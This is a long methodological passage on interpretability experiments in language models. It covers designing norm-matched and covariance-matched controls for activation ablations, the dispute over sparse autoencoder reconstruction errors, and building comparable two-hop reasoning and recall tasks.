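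Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much this choice matters. They compared edits built from the same features with different coefficients, after scaling each edit to the strength of a reference edit. On 24 inputs about gender agreement, the edits' effects differed from the reference edit's by an average of 0.085 logits when matched by total norm and 0.012 when matched at each position. The sample is small, and in one of their other comparisons matching by position did slightly worse. They also tried scaling the edits so that each changed the model's output distribution by the same amount. On 304 inputs where the model chose between "is" and "are", the reference edit switched the model's preference 175 times. Edits matched by total norm failed to reproduce 11 of those switches and edits matched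 by output reproduced them all, so equal norms do not guarantee equal disturbance, even between edits that use the same features.

The check in step 6 matters because models often store activations in half precision, which keeps only about three significant digits. A random change of length 28.3 spread over 4,096 entries is about 0.44 per entry. Half-precision numbers above 1,024 are at least 1 apart, so a change of 0.44 to an entry that large disappears in rounding. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the norm after rounding and accept a match only within 0.1%. Where the reference change is zero, they require the matched change to be exactly zero, and they exclude failed matches from the comparison. *DV-Lens* tolerates a mismatch of 2.5%. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) has the strictest rule, accepting a control only if its norm,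 stored in half precision, is identical to the target's. It also runs interventions that should do nothing, such as adding zero or replacing an activation with itself, to check whether the intervention code alone changes the output.

### Removing and adding change the length of h differently

The procedure above compares a removal with an addition, which leave h with different lengths even when the two changes are equally long. In the example, removing the target takes away 8% of the squared length, so h shrinks from 100 to √(10,000 − 800) = 95.9. A random vector of length 28.3 is nearly perpendicular to h, so adding it lengthens h to about √(10,000 + 800) = 103.9.

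In its commonest form, the normalisation step before the next layer computes

$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and then applies learned weights. Consider a feature unrelated to either change that extends 10 units in the intact h. After the removal, normalisation makes it 4.3% stronger than in the intact run, as if it extended 10.4 units. After the addition it becomes 3.8% weaker, as if it extended 9.6 units. The target ablation thus amplifies everything that survives, which is the source of some of the self-repair described earlier, and the control dampens it. This could make the control more damaging than its norm warrants and hide a real effect of the target.

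Scaling up a random projection does not avoid the problem. Reaching 28.3 would mean multiplying the random subspace's 4.9 by about 5.7. But a multiplier of 1 already removes all of h's component in the subspace. A larger multiplier adds a component in the opposite direction, and at 5.7 the norm of h grows to about 102.6. The energy-matched controls in the Chameleon experiment must overshoot in the same way whenever h has a smaller component along the random direction than along the target direction.

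One control that actually removes part of h is ablating a random 328-dimensional subspace, which takes out a component of length about 28.3 and leaves h with length 95.9. The number of dimensions has to vary from token to token, because the random subspace needs only 82 where the target holds 2% of the squared length. Random subspaces this large also remove a little of almost every feature, while the 10-dimensional target removes a lot of a few features.

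A more exact solution is to copy the part of the target's change that points along h. Any change Δ splits into a part parallel to h and a part perpendicular to it. The control can keep the parallel part and randomise only the perpendicular one:

$$\Delta_c = \frac{\Delta^\top h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h + \lVert \Delta_\perp\rVert\, w$$

where Δ⊥ is the perpendicular part and w is a random unit vector perpendicular to h. In the example, the parallel part shortens h by 8 and the perpendicular part has length 27.1. The control's norm is √(8² + 27.1²) = 28.3, and the new h has length √(92² + 27.1²) = 95.9, both the same as for the target. The formula works for any ablation, including mean and resample ablation, which may lengthen h or shorten it.

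Alternatively, the researcher can hold the length of h fixed in both conditions. Rescaling h after each intervention does this, but it changes the perturbation norms, so they have to be matched after the rescaling. A rotation keeps the length automatically. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, advocate rotations for steering models. They argue that in networks with normalisation layers, distorted norms push activations outside their usual range, accumulate from layer to layer, and make an intervention's strength unpredictable. Their method rotates h within a fixed plane. This would not work for a random control of this size, because a random plane contains only about 2.2 units of a vector of length 100, and even a half turn moves h by only about 4.4. The control's plane therefore has to contain h itself. Turning h by an angle θ towards a random perpendicular direction then moves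 it by 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), which equals 28.3 when θ is about 16.3 degrees.

Fixing the length also changes the target ablation, so the experiment no longer tests a plain projection. Copying the parallel part leaves the target ablation unchanged and seems the better default.

### Matching across a band of layers

When the target ablation acts at several layers in a row, the control should use the norms from the ablated run. In the earlier example, where a direction u was projected out after layers 10 and 11, these norms were 12 and 3.

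Scaling up a random projection by a multiplier fixed in advance can perturb the model far too much. With a multiplier of 5.7, the projection turns 4.9 units into about 23.3 units of the opposite sign at the first layer. Applying the same multiplier to those 23.3 units at the next layer changes h by about 134, which is more than the original length of h.

The control's directions at successive layers also matter, as do the signs of the changes. After layer 11, the intact run has 15 units along u and the target run has none, so they are 15 units apart in that direction. If the control adds 12 and then 3 units along one random direction, it also ends up 15 units from the intact run, ignoring how the layers respond to the changes. With a fresh random direction at each layer, the distance would be only √(12² + 3²) ≈ 12.4. If layer 11 had instead written −3 along u, the target run would have ended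 9 units from the intact run, but a control that copied only the lengths would still have ended 15 units away.

For a subspace, the researcher can preserve all of this by recording the k coordinates a = Uᵀh at each layer and position of the ablated run, and imposing

$$\Delta_c = -V a$$

where V is a random orthonormal basis that stays the same throughout one control run. Since V is orthonormal, ‖Va‖ = ‖a‖, so the norms agree everywhere without any scaling, and the changes keep their pattern across tokens and layers. If the control also copies the part parallel to h, the researcher has to recompute the correction at each layer, because h in the control run is no longer the h of the target run.

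The size of h also varies with depth. Dang and Ngo found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the norm grew quickly in the early layers, stabilised in the middle and rose sharply near the output. A change of 28.3 is 28% of a vector of length 100 but only 7% of one of length 400, so a control that used a single norm averaged over the band would be too strong at some layers and too weak at others. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 2026) handle this in steering by scaling the added vector by each token's own norm.

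The target and random ablations should impose equally large changes at each layer, but the perturbed runs need not end up equally far from the intact run in later layers. If later layers amplify the target's change and absorb the random one, that difference is part of the effect under study, and equalising it would remove what the experiment is meant to measure.

### Matching sets of features

The target may also be a set of features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector is multiplied by the feature's strength on that token. Ablating a set of features subtracts their part of the sum, and the norm of that part depends on the features' strengths and the angles between their vectors. If two features contribute vectors of length 3 and 4, removing both changes h by 5 when the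 vectors are perpendicular, by 7 when they point the same way and by 1 when they point in opposite directions.

Matching features one by one only roughly controls the size of the total perturbation. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 features associated with self-correction and compared them with three random sets of 26 features that were active equally often and equally strongly on average. Ablating the target features lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating the random sets raised it slightly to 4.2%. Such matched sets are much better controls than arbitrary ones, but their summed contributions can still differ in norm from the target's on any given token.

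Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, match the norm of their random control to that of the sum of the features they subtract. They asked whether a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, draws on the same concepts as the model's direct answer. Five open models answered questions from four datasets with and without a chain of thought, and the researchers kept the questions on which the two answers agreed. At each layer, they identified the features active at the answer position in both runs. They then subtracted these features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

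Their matched control uses features that were active only in the direct run. It adds them to the set in random order until

$$\Big|\,\lVert D a_S\rVert - \lVert D a_\cap\rVert\,\Big| \le \tau\,\lVert D a_\cap\rVert$$

where D is the matrix of feature vectors, a_S and a_∩ hold the strengths of the random and the shared features, and τ is the tolerance. The other comparisons vary which features go:

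| Features removed from the direct run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| As many random features as in the shared set, each active in only one of the two runs | Test whether any active features would do |
| As many random features, active only in the direct run | Test whether reuse by the chain of thought matters |
| Random features active only in the direct run, up to the matched norm | Test whether the size of the change explains the effect |
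| The shared features plus as many features active only in the direct run | Test whether the shared set misses anything important |
| The most strongly active features, as many as in the shared set | Estimate the largest effect for that number |

The next table gives the average fall in the answer's probability on three multiple-choice datasets, first for the shared features and then for the norm-matched control.

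| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.07 | 0.82 / 0.07 |

Wang and colleagues describe the control effects as close to zero and conclude that the shared features matter because of what they encode. The Qwen and Gemma results largely support this, since the matched control produced 8% to 21% of the target's effect, but in Llama it produced 43% to 50%. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama's figures were 0.037 for the target and 0.023 for the control.

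Llama also had few features left for the control. On LogiQA, an average of 13.4 features were shared and only 4.2 were active in the direct run alone. Those 4.2 would have to be unusually strong to match the norm of the shared features, and they were probably weak. Removing the most strongly active features did little more damage than removing the shared ones, which suggests that the shared set already contained most of the strong features. The appendix that defines the matching rule doesn't give a value for τ or a procedure for prompts where the features run out. Llama's norm-matched control did almost the same damage as the control matched only by count, as would happen if both used nearly all the leftover features. If the norm-matched control fell short of the target's norm, a proper comparison would favour the shared features less than the table suggests.

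In another check, Wang and colleagues removed features that were active only after the chain of thought. These features have a strength of zero in the direct run, so the study's formula subtracts nothing and the answer's probability should not change. Yet it fell by between 0.008 and 0.096 on average. The intervention code may therefore lower the probability slightly by itself, which would account for part of the matched control's effect. For Qwen3-1.7B on ARC-Easy, removing these features lowered the probability by 0.096, while the matched control lowered it by 0.066.

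Researchers should reshuffle the features when a random order overshoots the tolerance, and count the prompts on which no order succeeds. They should exclude those prompts from both the control's average and the target's, so that the two averages cover the same questions. If too few prompts remain, a random vector of the required length can replace the random features, although it doesn't resemble anything the autoencoder found in the model.

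## Choosing which kind of control answers which objection

Later layers respond more strongly to changes along some directions than along others, so whether a norm-matched control is fair depends on how the researcher chooses its directions. Researchers can answer different objections by choosing the directions in different ways.

### Why equal norm is not equal disturbance

Activations vary far more along some directions of the residual stream than along others, but a uniformly random direction extends about equally along all of them. For example, if activations in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream have a standard deviation of 2 along 500 dimensions and 0.1 along the other 500, a uniformly random change of length 10 has a component of length about 7.1 in each set of 500.

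This control could be too lenient. If later layers don't use the low-variance dimensions, only 7.1 of the 10 units of length have any effect. In a model that used just 100 of 4,096 dimensions, a uniformly random change of length 28.3 would put only about 4.4 units in the dimensions the model used.

The control could also be too harsh. Later layers may depend on the low-variance dimensions staying nearly constant, and the control moves each of them by about 0.32, which is more than three standard deviations. Ordinary prompts don't produce activations like that, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

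For small changes, *SteerCheck* gives a formula for the disturbance. It uses the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the change. The divergence is zero when the predictions stay the same. For a change of length c along a unit vector v,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond along each direction. Matching norms fixes c and leaves vᵀFv free. If vᵀFv is 0.0004 for the target and 0.0001 for a random direction, changes of length 28.3 produce divergences of 0.16 and 0.04. The random change would have to be twice as long to disturb the predictions equally.

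The formula fails for larger changes because the output can change abruptly. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated real activations from an early layer of GPT-2-small towards random directions. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations showed no such plateau. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes a similar pattern when researchers move gradually from one input's activation to another's. The output changes very little for most of the way, then changes suddenly.

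A change of 28.3 to a vector of length 100 turns it by only about 16 degrees. If the model under study has plateaus as wide as the one in GPT-2, a random control of that size could have no effect because it stays on the plateau, while a somewhat larger one might do great damage. Running the target and the control at several strengths, for example by removing half of the component and then all of it, would show whether the comparison depends on the size of the change.

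### The dispute over reconstruction errors

A better baseline has already changed one prominent conclusion about sparse autoencoders in language models. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation x exactly, so its reconstruction x̂ has an error x̂ − x of some length ε. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared these errors with random errors of length ε.

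The experiment used GPT-2-small and about 2 million tokens. One layer at a time, Gurnee replaced the residual stream with either its reconstruction or a random point at distance ε from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random point. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee concluded that the autoencoders make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of the model's representations.

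Gurnee tested two other explanations. The first was that reconstructions tend to be shorter vectors than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. The second was that errors at neighbouring tokens might reinforce one another, while independent random errors would not. But when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random control in nearly every case.

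The post listed a bad baseline among the remaining possibilities, with the example of a model that makes little use of 500 of its 1,000 dimensions. One commenter guessed that noise of equal norm was not a fair comparison. Another argued that the result might even favour the autoencoders. If the autoencoders had found the directions the model uses, an error along those directions would change a few features a lot, while random noise would change every feature too little to matter.

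Heimersheim and Mendel tried to make random directions more realistic. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moved an original activation towards one of these. The output changed sooner when they moved it towards another real activation instead, which suggested that real activations contain structure that the covariance does not capture.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified a flaw in that baseline. The direction x′ − x contains −x, so moving along it also removes the original activation. If x and x′ are perpendicular and equally long, half of the direction's squared length comes from −x. The experiment was therefore partly an ablation of everything the model had represented at that position.

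Lee and Heimersheim replaced this direction with the difference between two other activations:

$$g = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[g g^\top\right] = 2\Sigma$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The common mean cancels, the original activation plays no part, and the direction follows the variance pattern of real activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, it is also a mixture of the model's own concept directions, although some appear with a negative sign. They tried artificial activations and real ones for x₁ and x₂.

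At layer 6 of GPT-2-small, these differences changed the output more than uniformly random directions of the same length did. Directions that contained −x changed it even more. Without −x, real and artificial activations gave nearly the same result, so subtracting x probably explains most of the earlier gap between them.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated the reconstruction experiment. They confirmed the original finding with uniformly random errors, but with the new baselines, random errors did about as much damage as the autoencoder's errors at layer 6 and came closer to matching them at most other layers. They conclude that the autoencoder's errors are no longer "pathologically high", but the gap still varied a lot between layers, and they don't explain why.

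A favourable result for autoencoders also depended on the baseline. Every group of feature directions tested moved the output more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with the covariance-matched baseline, some groups moved it more and others less, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

Heimersheim later added a note to the original report with Mendel, expressing less confidence in its results on sensitive directions. Whether covariance is enough remains partly open. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from autoencoder features resembled real ones more closely when the features had realistic statistics, but still lacked the plateaus found around real activations.

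Reconstruction errors can be systematic without being unusually damaging. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Gurnee therefore seems to have been right that the errors are systematic, but the evidence that they do far more harm than other errors of the same size depended largely on the choice of baseline.

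### The ladder of controls

When an ablation reduces accuracy on two-hop questions more than a uniformly random change does, the target might matter because it serves reasoning, or merely because it lies where the model is sensitive to changes. The following controls help distinguish these explanations if the researcher matches the perturbation norm each time and runs both the reasoning and recall tasks.

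| Control | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random direction | Any change of this size would do the same | The direction may lie where the model is insensitive |
| Covariance-matched direction | Any change where activations vary this much would do the same | A random mixture may not resemble a single concept |
| Random features from the same dictionary | Any learned feature would do the same | The features may be irrelevant to the prompt |
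| Unrelated concept | Losing any concept would do the same | Losing a related concept might do the same |
| Same edit at another position | The edit would work anywhere | Later layers may not use the other position |
| Another prompt's activation | Any realistic replacement would do the same | The replacement may bring in misleading facts |

Many studies use only the control in the first row. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened a direction associated with declining to answer and compared it with uniformly random unit vectors. The random vectors produced no clear trend, and the paper concludes that orientation, not magnitude, explains the effect. This comparison rules out the possibility that any direction would work, but not that many high-variance directions would. The control also consisted of a single generation run.

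A stronger control doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to encourage a behaviour, with three controls: random vectors of the same norm, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero.

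### Covariance-matched directions and their overlap with the target

A researcher can build a covariance-matched control by subtracting one real activation from another, as Lee and Heimersheim did, and scaling the difference to the target's norm. This avoids estimating the covariance matrix Σ, which has millions of entries. Both activations should come from the same layer as the intervention and from prompts outside the test set.

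Some controls should contain −h, despite the flaw in the earlier baseline. A projection removes part of h, so its control should remove the same amount. The researcher can copy the part of the target's change along h, as in the previous section, and use a covariance-matched direction instead of a uniformly random one for the perpendicular part.

Covariance matching creates another difficulty, because its random directions may overlap with the target. If u is the target's unit vector and g a covariance-matched draw, then roughly

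$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2(g, u)\right] \approx \frac{u^\top \Sigma u}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

which is the target's share of the total variance. For the fitted directions mentioned earlier, which held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, a typical cosine would be between 0.13 and 0.22 in size. For a uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions it would be about 0.016.

Overlaps of this size can matter. *SteerCheck* tested a direction intended to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It compared this target direction with 960 random ones, scaling each to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence. The target direction raised the score by 4.232.

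| Random directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of their effects | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.349 | 0% |
| Within the eight directions of highest variance | 3.841 | 7.8% |
| Target rebuilt with random signs | 4.115 | 25.3% |

The target is an average of differences between paired examples, so the researchers rebuilt it by reversing randomly chosen differences before averaging. Under the study's strict threshold, the target passed against the uniform and high-variance directions but failed against the rebuilt ones. Only four of the 320 rebuilt directions exceeded the target's effect, and all four were nearly the same direction as the target, with cosines above 0.80 to it. Across all the random draws, those with a cosine of about 0.12 averaged 54% of the target's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.30 averaged 73%. These figures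 come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Uniformly random directions point away from the target as often as towards it, but they also raised the score, by an average of 1.120. This is 26.5% of the target's effect, so some of that effect seems to have come from disturbance in general.

A random direction can overlap with the target, so a control might cause damage because it contains enough of the target to have the same effect. Researchers should report this overlap. They can also remove the overlapping part before scaling the control to the target's norm, so that the control tests only other directions. If it still reproduces the damage, the damage is not specific to the target.

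Scaling by KL divergence, as *SteerCheck* does, directly addresses unequal sensitivity. In a study of reasoning, the researcher scales the random change until it alters the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the target ablation does, then compares the damage each does to performance on two-hop and single-fact questions. The scaling prompts must be separate from the test questions, or the procedure would equalise the effect under study. Ordinary text may also require some reasoning, in which case the control would be too strong. It seems best to run this control alongside the norm-matched one.

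### Random features from the same dictionary

A covariance-matched direction mixes many concepts. If the target is a single autoencoder feature, another feature from the same dictionary makes a closer comparison.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested features that supposedly control whether a model reveals personal data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical records containing names, patient numbers, telephone numbers and email addresses. At three layers per model, they selected the feature for each kind of data whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct data. Their edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution, which reversed the contribution rather than just removing it.

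The uniform control applied a change of the same length at every token along a random direction. The dictionary control applied changes of that length along the directions of 20 other features. The three configurations below all concern names.

| Model and layer | Against uniformly random directions | Random features that did more than the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 8 | Target much stronger | 14 of 20 |
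| Llama, layer 16 | Target much stronger | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | Target weaker | 20 of 20 |

At layer 8 of Llama, most other features were more effective than the chosen one, even though the selection procedure had chosen it for its effectiveness. The uniform control alone would have made it look specific to names. At layer 16, the chosen feature passed both controls, and suppressing it changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one percentage point. In Gemma, even uniformly random directions reduced the probability of the correct name more than the target did, so they are not always a lenient control.

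When Lee and colleagues considered only the fall in probability, 17 of the 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data looked successful. They also required the correct data to rank worse and the effects to be at least five times those of the uniform control. Only one combination, names at layer 16 of Llama, met all three requirements.

Dictionary controls can also be harsh, because most features are inactive on any given token. Subtracting a large amount of a randomly chosen feature then gives it a negative strength, which the autoencoder would never assign. Using only features that are active on the prompt, as Wang and colleagues did in the study described in the previous section, avoids this when enough are available. The dictionary may also be less meaningful than it looks. Lee and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which random features performed about as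 well as trained ones on several standard tests.

### An unrelated concept, and the Minerva study

Suppose the web-spinning question read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs in my garden is". The model presumably represents both "garden" and "spider", but needs only "spider" to answer. Removing the same amount along the "garden" direction as along the "spider" direction would test whether losing any concept in the prompt disrupts the model's answers to two-hop questions.

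Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used several concept controls on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They asked it questions that assumed a falsehood, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. They selected 25 prompts on which the model accepted the falsehood even though the true name was still readable in its residual stream. They read the name with J-lens vectors, directions that each make the model more likely to say a particular token.

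While the model generated a new answer, they projected out the J-lens vector of the false name at all positions in layers 19 to 29. The study has four arms, with the same 25 prompts in each:

| Direction projected out | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |

Two people judged the first two arms without knowing which was which, while the zeros in the other two arms came from an automatic search for the true name. Removing the false name also made three answers worse. A paired test comparing the 11 corrections with none gives p = 0.001.

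Davide and Collovà describe the random direction as having equal norm, but this is the norm of the direction vector, which has no effect on a projection. They don't report how much each projection removed. If the false name's direction accounted for 1% of the squared length of h, projecting it out would remove a component 10% as long as h, compared with about 1.6% for a typical random direction in Minerva's 4,096 dimensions. The study also used only one random direction. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many outputs a random change as large as the target's would alter, and the difference between 22 and 7 changed outputs may partly reflect a difference in size.

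The paper argues that the true-name arm answers this objection, because it perturbed the model about as much as the target arm and corrected nothing. But the true-name arm changed 12 outputs, whereas the target arm changed 22. It also could hardly have corrected an answer, since it removed the direction that makes the model say the right name. In another test, the same operation removed the true name from 99 of 116 answers that had been correct. The unrelated token would be a fairer comparison, but removing it changed only three outputs, so it was probably a very small perturbation.

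The result is still fairly good evidence that the false name's direction matters, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce the right name 11 times in 25. Studies of reasoning usually measure a loss of accuracy, which almost any large disturbance can cause, so an unmatched control would be a much more serious weakness there.

A stronger experiment would compare removing the target with making changes of the same size along many random directions and along the directions of other names of the same kind, such as Vienna in the question about London. The previous section describes how to match the sizes. If removing "Vienna" also made the model reject the false premise, the effect would not be specific to the name in the prompt.

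### Another position and another prompt

All the controls so far keep the intervention in the same place and vary its direction. A researcher may also claim that the model uses information at a particular position, such as the sentence where it writes down an intermediate step. The researcher can test that claim by making the same edit at a different position.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with Qwen3-4B. Their prompts listed invented facts about made-up names, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each step before the answer. For every step, they also ran a version of the prompt in which one altered fact led to a different name. They took the activations at that name and inserted them into the original run where the model had written the corresponding step. If the model used what it had written,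 its final answer should change to the one implied by the new name.

At layer 8, inserting the activations at the written step changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of 851 interventions. Inserting the same activations at a random position outside the steps did so in 11.3%. Information about the new name was therefore much more effective at the written step than elsewhere. The random positions may have had some effect because attention heads can sometimes retrieve the name from the wrong place, although the paper doesn't test this.

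The two conditions inserted identical vectors, but the perturbation norms, which measure the distance between each inserted activation and the one it replaces, probably differed. At a written step, one made-up name replaces another, while a random position may hold punctuation or a word like "is". The change was therefore probably larger at the random position, which would make the low figure of 11.3% more convincing. With a projection, the change at the random position could instead be smaller, because an activation may have a large component along a concept's direction at one position and almost none at another. In that case, the researcher has to apply the recorded change instead of repeating the projection.

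Later computation also uses some positions more than others. An edit made after the model had given its answer changed no answers, as expected. This confirmed that the procedure was working, but such an edit would be useless as a control for position. In the web-spinning question, an edit at "webs" needs to be compared with an edit at another content word, such as "number", because the opening "The" probably contributes little to any answer.

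Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also inserted activations from unrelated items, using names that didn't appear in the current prompt. The model answered with the inserted name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it wasn't simply repeating whatever they inserted.

For a two-hop question, a suitable donor prompt could separate the effect of losing the intermediate from the disruption caused by inserting an activation. The researcher might replace an activation in the web-spinning question with one from "The number of legs on the animal that catches flies in silk is", which has the same intermediate. If the model still answers 8, the insertion itself does little harm. If the replaced activation carries the animal's identity, a donor prompt about an insect should then change the answer to 6 at the same perturbation norm.

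## Making reasoning and recall tasks comparable

A matched control is meant to disturb the model as much as the target ablation does, but one task may still break more easily than the other. Running the control on both tasks reveals this difference in fragility but doesn't remove it. If two-hop questions are much more fragile than single-fact questions, a control that disturbs the model slightly less than the target ablation will make the ablation look as if it selectively damages two-hop reasoning. Because no control is perfect, researchers also need tasks that are about equally fragile.

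### How generic damage can look like damage to reasoning

Suppose an ablation's only effect is to disrupt lookups at random, so that each one survives with probability 0.9. Accuracy is then 90% on one-hop questions, 0.9² = 81% on two-hop questions and 0.9³ = 73% on three-hop questions. This model has no reasoning component to damage, so longer chains fail more often only because they contain more lookups.

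If each lookup survives with probability s, the losses on one-hop and two-hop questions are

$$1 - s \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - s^2 = (1 + s)(1 - s)$$

Compounding alone can therefore make the two-hop loss at most twice the one-hop loss. In the first section's invented example, single-fact accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, so s is about 0.97. Compounding alone would lower two-hop accuracy from 90% to about 84%, but accuracy fell to 40%, so something else must have contributed.

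The calculation assumes that the lookups survive independently of each other, which is false if the damage affects some prompts more than others. For example, if lookups always survive on half the prompts and survive 80% of the time on the other half, one-hop accuracy is still 90%, but two-hop accuracy is 82%. Two-hop accuracy would be 90% if the two lookups always failed together and 80% if they never failed together.

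The calculation also assumes that a lookup works as well inside a chain as on its own. This is less plausible, because the second lookup in a chain depends on the result of the first and has fewer layers left.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this assumption in intact models. They tested each model on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, and also asked for each component fact separately. The table gives accuracy, calculated from their counts, on the full questions for which the model knew every component fact.

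| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama3-8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

If lookups worked as well in a chain as on their own, every figure would be 100%. Llama's figures don't fit a constant success rate per lookup either. Its 59% accuracy on two hops implies about 77% per lookup, which would give 35% on four hops rather than the observed 41%.

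Differences in confidence can produce a much larger gap than compounding. Let m be the margin, in logits, between the correct answer and its closest competitor. If a disturbance shifts this margin by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

$$P(\text{the model gets the answer wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, a recall question with a margin of 4 fails 2% of the time and a two-hop question with a margin of 1 fails 31% of the time. The disturbance is the same in both cases, but the loss is more than ten times as large on the two-hop question.

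### Answer format, floors and ceilings

The answer format affects how much of the damage shows up in accuracy. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses evenly among n options on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1 - k}{n}$$

On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing makes a fall in knowledge from 90% to 60% appear as a fall in accuracy from 92.5% to 70%. On free-form questions, where guessing rarely works, accuracy would fall by the full 30 points. An experiment with multiple-choice recall questions and free-form reasoning questions would therefore show more damage to reasoning even if the ablation had destroyed the same share of each. This affects how to interpret Claude's results on multiple-choice and free-form tasks, which come later.

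A researcher can correct for guessing by solving the formula for k, but the correction assumes that the model guesses evenly among all four options. If the damaged model can still rule out two of them, the same 30-point loss of knowledge lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, and the correction recovers only 20 of those points. Using one format for both tasks, preferably free-form, is safer.

Answer length can also affect the comparison, because a free-form answer is correct only if all its tokens are. If each token stays correct under ablation with probability 0.97, a one-token answer such as "8" stays correct 97% of the time and a three-token name 91%.

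If the intact model scores 20% on a reasoning task, ablation can lower its score by at most 20 points, which could hide severe damage. A correct recall answer with a margin of 4 logits over the next-best answer can lose 3 of them and still be correct, so recall may look intact after substantial damage. Reporting the change in margin alongside accuracy would reveal this damage to recall.

### Building matched questions

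*Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes a convenient way to compose two-hop questions. A fact consists of a source, a relation and a target, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). A second fact, (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), uses the first fact's target as its source. Joining the two facts and leaving out the intermediate, John Lennon, gives "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

To turn such questions into a fair test, the researcher can proceed as follows:

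1. Choose pairs of facts that share an intermediate. Ask the model for each fact separately, in several phrasings, and keep the pairs it reliably knows.
2. Join each pair into a two-hop question and discard the questions that the model can answer without the intermediate.
3. Keep the questions that the intact model answers correctly straight away, without writing the intermediate first.
4. Use the second fact of each pair as the matching recall question. "The number of legs on a spider is" and the web-spinning question have the same answer, so answer type and length match automatically. Test the first fact as well, because losing it would make the two-hop question fail whether or not the ablation affected reasoning.
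5. Give both questions the same instructions, the same format and about the same number of tokens.
6. Record the intact model's margin on every question, and compare recall and two-hop questions with similar margins.
7. Add a harder recall set, made of obscure facts that the model knows but is about as unsure of as its two-hop answers.

Many ablations act at every position, so a longer question receives more changes. The web-spinning question has eleven words and the spider question has eight. Extending the spider question to "The number of legs on a spider living in gardens is" brings it to eleven words, and it still requires only one fact.

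Few ordinary recall questions have margins as low as those of two-hop questions, so the comparison needs a harder recall set of obscure facts. If an ablation leaves easy recall intact but damages recall of obscure facts as much as two-hop answers, the fragility of low-margin answers explains the result. If recall of obscure facts also stays intact, that explanation becomes much less likely, though still possible because a model may store obscure facts differently from common ones.

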